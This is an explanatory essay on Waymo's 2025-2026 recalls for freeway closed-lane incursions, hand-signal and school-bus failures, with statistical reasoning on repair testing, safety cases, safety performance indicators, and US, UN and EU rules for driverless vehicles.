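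Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. According to the amended filing, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the return of its freeway service on July 30, with Phoenix first and the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the Phoenix return a day earlier. The dates are consistent if the cars returned to freeways without public passengers in June and the public service resumed at the end of July, but the filing doesn't specify who was on board in June.

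The incursions then resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) draws on Waymo's later recall documents to report eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents when it acted against the company. According to the department's dates, reported in the Associated Press story *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), three cars entered the Route 101 construction zone on November 5, and another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco on November 6. The Route 101 cars therefore belong to the earlier group of eight, not to the three incidents on November 9.

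The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, and the news came out on November 17. Waymo told the Associated Press that it had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets on November 11. The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

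Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. As of November 30, it had no final remedy and was keeping driverless cars off freeways, and the California ban remained in force. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

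The two groups of incidents are similar in size, with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts can't show whether the June update reduced the rate of incidents, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it had a larger fleet and had added Austin to its freeway service. Nobody outside the company can calculate the change in rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. The counts do show that a serious problem remained after the update, which was enough for the DMV to act.

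### The officer behind the traffic

The companion recall, 26E087, concerns people who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the May 8, 2026 crash that led to it. An officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

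The car had interpreted the officer's signal correctly but stopped following it when the officer went out of view. A Cruise robotaxi made a related mistake in 2023, when it lost track of a woman it had just hit and moved off. In both cases, the software needed to retain information from a few seconds earlier.

Engineers fixing this failure must decide how long the car should obey an officer's instruction to stop. If the car proceeds too soon, it may drive into cross traffic again, but if it waits for the officer to signal it to go, it may stand at the intersection long after the officer has left. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to wait until it has a clear view of where the officer stood and, if nobody is there, ask a remote assistant. Waymo has not published which rule it chose.

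Waymo began sending the update in mid-September and finished on November 6, the day one of its cars tried to pass the highway patrol. The company describes the update as a correction for intersections, so a car that had received it might not have handled police on a freeway any better.

### School buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software.

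The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way. According to Waymo, the features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

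On September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet, Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first event that the company later linked to this cause. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses passed. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction before the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between November 5 and 17. Waymo decided on the recall in December, and it covered 3,067 systems. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour.

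This explanation may not cover all the incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, so some may have happened before the August release. Waymo's engineers were also looking into "increased rates" of passing, which implies that the cars had passed some buses before the increase. Correcting the new fault would not necessarily prevent failures of that earlier kind.

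Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district counted 20 by December 1 and told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that the latest citation came after Waymo said the problem was fixed. In an earlier letter, according to The Robot Report, the district complained of five violations after Waymo had assured it that the software was up to date. Since the rollout took almost two weeks, some of those five cars may still have had the old version. The rollout cannot explain a case from January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

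In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. This could be true even if the update helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and almost a year has passed since the update. If, hypothetically, there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60 percent.

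Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and reports it. In December 2025, the company claimed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). To support such a claim, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed, but its statements include neither number.

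### Why a repair can fail

Engineers work from the failures they have recorded, so a repair may fit those cases too closely. Suppose Waymo had replayed all 13 construction-zone events from the spring in simulation and the new software had handled every one. Even if these were 13 independent examples of difficult closures, the software could still fail at up to 21 percent of similar ones. The evidence is weaker than that because the events happened on only three dates and several cars may have met the same closure. If engineers also used the events to develop the repair, success on them is weak evidence about any others. Developers can keep some closures out of the repair work and use them only for the final test. They should hold back whole closures, since a recording of one car at a closure contains much of what the next car saw there.

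Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in response to the June recall, suggests that Waymo's measures after the April events amounted to something like keeping cars out of mapped construction zones. Such a measure suits the Phoenix cases, in which the closures were planned in advance and the cars missed the signs at the ramps. It would do much less for a car already on the freeway that sees a gap between cones. The autumn incursions strengthen Koopman's case because they followed a broader software repair.

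A repair can also shift the balance between two legitimate goals. As a simplified example, suppose a car faces a hazard in its lane and gives a cost of 8 to staying there. The adjacent lane may be closed. The software calculates the cost of moving into it as

cost of moving = P · w

where *P* is the probability it gives to the lane being closed and *w* is the penalty for entering a closed lane. It chooses the lower cost.

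| Penalty *w* | Closure recognised (*P* = 0.9) | Closure mostly missed (*P* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5, so the car enters | 0.5, so the car enters |
| 20 | 18, so the car stays | 2, so the car enters |
| 100 | 90, so the car stays | 10, so the car stays |

With a penalty of 5, the car enters the closed lane even when it recognises the closure. Raising the penalty to 20 corrects this but doesn't help if perception has mostly missed the closure. A penalty of 100 keeps the car out in both cases. But a stray cone beside an open lane might also give a *P* of 0.1, and the car would then stay behind the hazard when it could safely have moved away. Better recognition avoids this trade-off by raising *P* at real closures and lowering it elsewhere. Waymo's June remedy changed both recognition and priorities, which was sensible given the two causes it had named.

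Finally, the repaired cars may meet a new variant of the problem. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. The incident of November 6 involved a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris ahead. There may be no cones or closure signs. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break might not have met that condition.

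Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he could work out its purpose from the flashing lights and the swerving, so he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A repair would generalise in the same way if it taught the car that police who block every lane want traffic to stay back, whatever the reason. Engineers can test for this by leaving one kind of closure out of training and checking whether the car still responds correctly to it.

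### How many closures make a convincing test?

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a repaired car enters fewer than 1 in 500 of the freeway closures it meets. By the rule of three, *n* closures without an incursion put the rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so the operator needs

3/n ≤ 1/500, or n ≥ 1,500 closures

without a single incursion. After one incursion, the requirement rises to about 2,400.

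A good repair can easily fail this test. The next table gives the chance that a car gets through 1,500 independent closures without an incursion, depending on its true incursion rate.

| True incursion rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |

A car with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is four times better than the target but would still fail the test more than half the time. To have a good chance of passing, an operator has to build a car far better than the requirement or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

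The closures also have to be distinct, because 50 cars that pass the same row of cones in one night count as far fewer than 50 independent trials. A fleet that met 20 new closures a night would need 75 nights to reach 1,500. If most of those were ramps with clear signs, the test would reveal little about how the cars handle gaps between cones or police traffic breaks.

Waymo's test drivers can gather this evidence without exposing passengers or road crews to a driverless car. But a driver who takes over just before the car reaches the cones prevents the incursion that the test is supposed to count. Engineers could count every such takeover as a failure, which makes the car look worse than it is, or simulate what the car would have done next, which requires an accurate simulator.

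Even a rate of 1 in 500 may be too high, because a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week would still enter two of them. Showing with the same confidence that the fleet averages less than one incursion a year would take about 156,000 closures without an incursion, or three years of driving. Road testing can therefore reveal that a repair has failed badly, but the operator also needs simulation, track tests and a convincing explanation of the cause to justify claiming a very low rate.

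### Updating every car at once

Developers often reply that they can correct a mistake across a whole driverless fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. When police stop a person for passing a school bus, at most that person drives better afterwards. Waymo owns its cars, so it doesn't have to wait for customers to bring them in for repair. It updated the whole affected fleet in less than two weeks in both November 2025 and June 2026.

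This is a real advantage, but most of the time each repair took went on noticing the pattern, finding the cause and preparing a correction, and only a small part on installing the software. The school-bus repair took about eight weeks from the first event that Waymo linked to the fault to the end of the update. The freeway repair took 11 weeks from the first Phoenix event, and the hand-signal repair took 26 weeks from the crash. Until the update arrived, every car with the faulty software could make the same mistake unless Waymo restricted its driving.

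Updates also spread new errors. Waymo's August 2025 release gave thousands of cars a fault around school buses that, by the company's account, was new. Thousands of human drivers don't normally pick up the same mistaken belief about the law in one month. Staged releases reduce this danger, but the August release had reached most of the fleet before Waymo recorded the first event it linked to the fault.

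The reply is most convincing when engineers understand a defect precisely and can test the correction against many new examples. It is weaker for freeway closures, where Waymo updated every car in June but the fleet was entering closed lanes again by October. Waymo can fairly point to its wider record, since it says its cars have 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse than human drivers do. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* repeats that figure from Waymo's own data. Even if the figure is right, it averages over all kinds of driving, so it doesn't show how often a car will drive through a line of cones, which road workers behind the cones need to know.

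## Safety cases and what regulators require

Road workers and passengers can't inspect a car's software, so its developer has to explain why the car is safe enough to drive. This explanation is usually a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

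Hodge and colleagues describe how a safety case works for components that learn from data. Engineers identify how a component, such as a pedestrian detector, could contribute to a hazard, and they set safety requirements for that component. Independent testers then check the trained model against those requirements. The safety case also states its assumptions about the car and the roads, and the developer has to keep the case valid for as long as the car is in service.

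### Arguing about conditions nobody has listed

A safety case can cover conditions that nobody has thought of by making claims about them as a group. The developer can use a Good-Turing estimate from its logs to argue that it has searched widely enough that unlisted conditions are uncommon. It can also argue that the car doesn't need to recognise an object because it reacts to general properties, such as being solid and in the car's path. Slow driving limits the harm when the reaction is wrong, and monitoring lets the operator restrict the fleet before many cars repeat the mistake.

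Suppose new types make up 1.2 percent of encounters, the car mishandles 1 new type in 200, and 1 in 50 of those mistakes injures somebody (the last two figures are invented). The expected harm from new types is then

0.012 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1.2 injuries per million encounters.

The 1 in 200 figure is the hardest to defend because nobody can test the car on a type of situation that nobody has imagined. A developer can approximate such a test by keeping whole categories of object or road layout out of development and using them only in the final test. This assumes that new situations on the road will be no harder than the ones held back.

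A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as when a car hits a mattress it should have detected. Others undermine the evidence for the claim, as when an engineer discovers that supposedly unfamiliar test objects were in the training set. A useful safety case lists the defeaters its writers looked for and what they found, because people who look only for evidence that supports a claim can usually find some.

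### One branch: unfamiliar objects

In a hypothetical safety case, a developer claims that on city streets at up to 35 mph, its car hits an unfamiliar solid object in its path in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. One sub-claim allows 1 detection failure in 2,000 encounters, and a second allows the same rate of response failures. A third covers what happens after the car enters service.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
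|---|---|---|
| The car detects the object in time to stop | Track tests with objects kept out of training; simulated rain and darkness | Both detection channels miss the same low, dark objects |
| The car then slows, stops or steers round it safely | Braking measurements; closed-loop simulation with faulty sensors | Wet roads lengthen the stop; the planner discards the warning |
| The operator notices failures and restricts the fleet within a day | Audits of recordings; past response times | The reviewing software relies on the same wrong labels as the car |

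By the rule of three, establishing the detection figure of 1 in 2,000 by direct testing requires 6,000 different objects without a miss. If the developer has only 300, and neither the camera channel nor a separate lidar check misses any of them, the same rule limits each channel's miss rate to about 1 percent. If both rates were 1 percent and the misses were independent, the two channels would miss the same object once in 10,000 encounters, well below the allowed 1 in 2,000. But any correlation above about 0.04 would push the joint miss rate over that limit, and the sub-claim would fail. The 300 objects provide almost no evidence about the correlation.

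The sub-claims also depend on one another. The car needs 38 metres to stop from 35 mph, with half a second of delay and braking at 4 m/s². If rain reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 49 metres. Tests showing that the car detects objects at 40 metres therefore support the claim only on dry roads, even if rain has no effect on the sensors.

*Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to look for such combinations: model the car's components and surroundings, then inject faults into a simulation under different conditions. In the paper's case study, an object detector worked well in daytime and at dawn but was vulnerable when something blocked part of the camera's view. Results like these can expose a defeater, but the paper reports no failure rates, so they can't support a figure such as 1 in 2,000.

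For the third sub-claim, the developer should promise to restrict operation quickly rather than to repair the fault quickly. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo limited where its cars could drive, but its school-bus correction took about eight weeks.

### What an out-of-distribution detector adds

Hodge and colleagues see uses for OOD detection throughout development. Before training, it can reveal parts of the operational design domain (ODD) that the data don't cover, helping to test any claim that the data are complete. On the road, it can show that the car has left the conditions for which the safety case holds.

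They want measurable requirements for the detector, such as a stated false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, rather than just "a robust OOD detector". The units also matter for a car, because a detector could meet a per-frame requirement and still give hundreds of false alarms an hour. A requirement written as missed objects per thousand and false alarms per hour would expose this problem.

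Their survey also describes drawbacks of two types of detector. A detector inside the perception model needs no second algorithm, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's, which weakens any argument that it is an independent check. A separate detector wrapped around the model gives independent predictions but often works only with that model, so a developer that replaces its perception network may have to collect evidence for the detector again.

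Poor labels are another danger. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 detection methods in which training on unreliable labels clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict. Many of the methods couldn't distinguish familiar images that the classifier had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. A safety case that uses a detector therefore also depends on the people or software that labelled its training data.

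### Safety performance indicators

Some assumptions in the safety case will prove false only after the car enters service. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the developer must treat the claim as doubtful. Developers use SPIs to check whether the argument for letting the fleet drive still holds, unlike a runtime monitor, which checks whether a car can drive safely in its current scene.

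The branch above allows both channels to miss 1 unfamiliar object in 2,000. The operator can count how often neither channel registered such an object until the car was too close to stop. Most of these cases will be harmless because the car can steer round the object, so the count can rise before anyone gets hurt. The allowance is five cases in 10,000 encounters. An alarm set at ten would go off falsely about 3 percent of the time if the true rate were exactly the allowed rate, and would catch a rate four times as high more than 99 percent of the time. Objects that the car never registers don't enter the count, so people also have to review a sample of the recordings.

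Suppose the safety case assumes that remote assistants answer 99 percent of requests within 30 seconds, and that the fleet normally sends 25 requests every five minutes. The threshold could be four late answers among 25. If requests were independent, the fleet would reach that threshold by chance about once a month. In a blackout like San Francisco's, where one cause slows many answers at once, it would reach the threshold within minutes.

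A threshold is useful only if people have agreed beforehand what to do when it is crossed. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that sets out the immediate action, how to assess an alert's impact and how to correct the problem. The immediate action might be to stop sending cars into the affected district if answers are slow, or to lower the fleet's top speed if detections are late, since a slower car needs less distance to stop.

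### Standards and rules in late 2026

Three technical documents guide developers who write safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself and includes safety performance indicators (SPIs). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

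The United Nations has written rules for driverless vehicles that many countries could share. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them on 24 June and expected them to enter into force in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for draft Regulation No. 185, the version meant for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. This version will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of governments object within six months of 30 July. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a parallel text that countries can write into their own laws, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

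The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They came with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, adds requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the European Commission intends to lift that limit.

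The US federal government doesn't approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify their vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. California does require a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules the state approved on 28 April 2026.

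| Instrument | Leaving the ODD, and fallback | Unknown hazards | Information from service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The safety case must cover both | The safety case must address them | SPIs feed back into the case |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design guidance for the whole vehicle | Guidance on testing and validation | Monitoring after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mostly left to vehicle-level standards | Gaps in data and limits of AI models | Monitoring of AI components |
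| UN regulation (draft) | Performance requirements for failures as well as normal driving | Audited safety management and a safety case | Continuous monitoring and reports to authorities |
| EU rules | For valet parking, a stop after recognised damage or misuse | Set scenarios, plus any the authority adds | Reports to authorities |
| US federal policy | No specific rule for driving software | Recall once a defect is known | Crash and defect reports |
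| California | A description of how the car reacts and stops | A safety case that includes SOTIF and AI safety | Collisions, mileage, system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking |

A co-chair of the UN working group said its drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach suits unlisted conditions, because nobody can write tests for them in advance, but the result then depends heavily on how well the authority can judge a safety argument. A June proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would help a little by requiring manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulator they use.

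The European valet-parking rules are much more specific. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in the direction it is driving. This is realistic partly because the car can't exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, a car with the same delay and braking as before stops in 13 metres. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. But the manufacturer specifies that object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The tests therefore show whether the car meets its manufacturer's own limit, and the authority still has to judge whether that limit is low enough to protect, say, a crawling child.

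### What California's rules would catch

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a company must submit before its cars can carry the public. The company must certify that the cars can't drive themselves in areas outside the ODD. For fog, snow, construction zones and similar conditions, it must either design the cars not to operate in them or explain how they will safely stop driving themselves. It must also describe how a car will stop if a system fails, "to the extent practicable" at a safe distance from moving traffic.

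Cars must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. These distances provide little evidence about rare conditions. A condition that occurs on average once every 17,000 miles has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 50,000. For anything rarer, the department depends on the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review. It approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a standard that has no numerical threshold.

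A company needs new approval before it adds a type of road, an area or different hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. A new software release isn't on that list. Waymo's August 2025 release changed none of these things, but by the company's account it introduced a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. Reviewing every release would probably delay urgent corrections, but without such reviews the company would have to show in its own safety case why a release hadn't weakened the earlier evidence.

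The reporting duties can also miss a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane, because it may not crash, brake hard, break down or get stuck. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when they see a car break a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reports that the company must respond within 72 hours. An SPI that compared the cars' routes with the highway department's closure records could find the closed-lane entries that no officer saw.

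The rules for emergencies are more exact. Since July, companies have had to certify that, within two minutes of an official's electronic message, they will direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments had wanted a direct link of this kind after the blackout. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and a car stuck at a junction with no working traffic lights may not be able to follow it.

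### Crash rates or specific duties

Regulators could judge driverless cars by a statistic, such as crashes per mile compared with human drivers, or by duties that apply in each case, such as never entering an active work zone. The UN rules require performance at least equal to that of a "competent human driver", which could refer to the total harm over many miles or to what a competent driver would have done at a particular work zone.

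The best argument for a rate is that it includes harm from every cause, even those nobody anticipated. A list of duties, like a list of test scenarios, can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list. A rate also accounts for the people who would have been hurt if humans had done the driving. In a hypothetical example, human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over some distance, including two road workers, while robotaxis would seriously injure 20, including five road workers. Taking every robotaxi off the road because of those five injuries would result in 80 more serious injuries overall.

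But the same figures also support imposing duties. The risk to road workers has more than doubled, and the lower risk to passengers elsewhere doesn't protect them. A human driver can't excuse driving through a coned-off work zone by pointing to a perfect record. Breaches of duty also reveal problems sooner than a death rate does, because a single car entering a coned-off work zone shows that something is wrong.

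Engineers can't guarantee that a car will never enter a closed road or lane, since with enough driving the software will eventually misread a closure. Such a duty can also conflict with safety, for example if the only way to avoid a person is to cross into a closed lane. California allows for such conflicts in traffic law generally, which the cars must obey "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of their occupants or other road users. A duty works better if it requires the operator to report a breach, find the cause and keep its cars away from that condition until it can show they handle it.

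The two approaches conflict less if a regulator can restrict only part of a fleet's driving. In the example, keeping the robotaxis away from active work zones might prevent most of the five injuries and preserve most of the benefit. California's rules allow the department to restrict a fleet by place, type of road, weather, hours or number of cars, and its ban on Waymo's freeway driving left the city service running. The department must lift a restriction once it is satisfied by the company's data on how it has dealt with the problem, but the rules don't specify how much data is enough. For freeway closures, the department would have to choose an acceptable failure rate, which would determine how many closures the cars must pass without an incursion.
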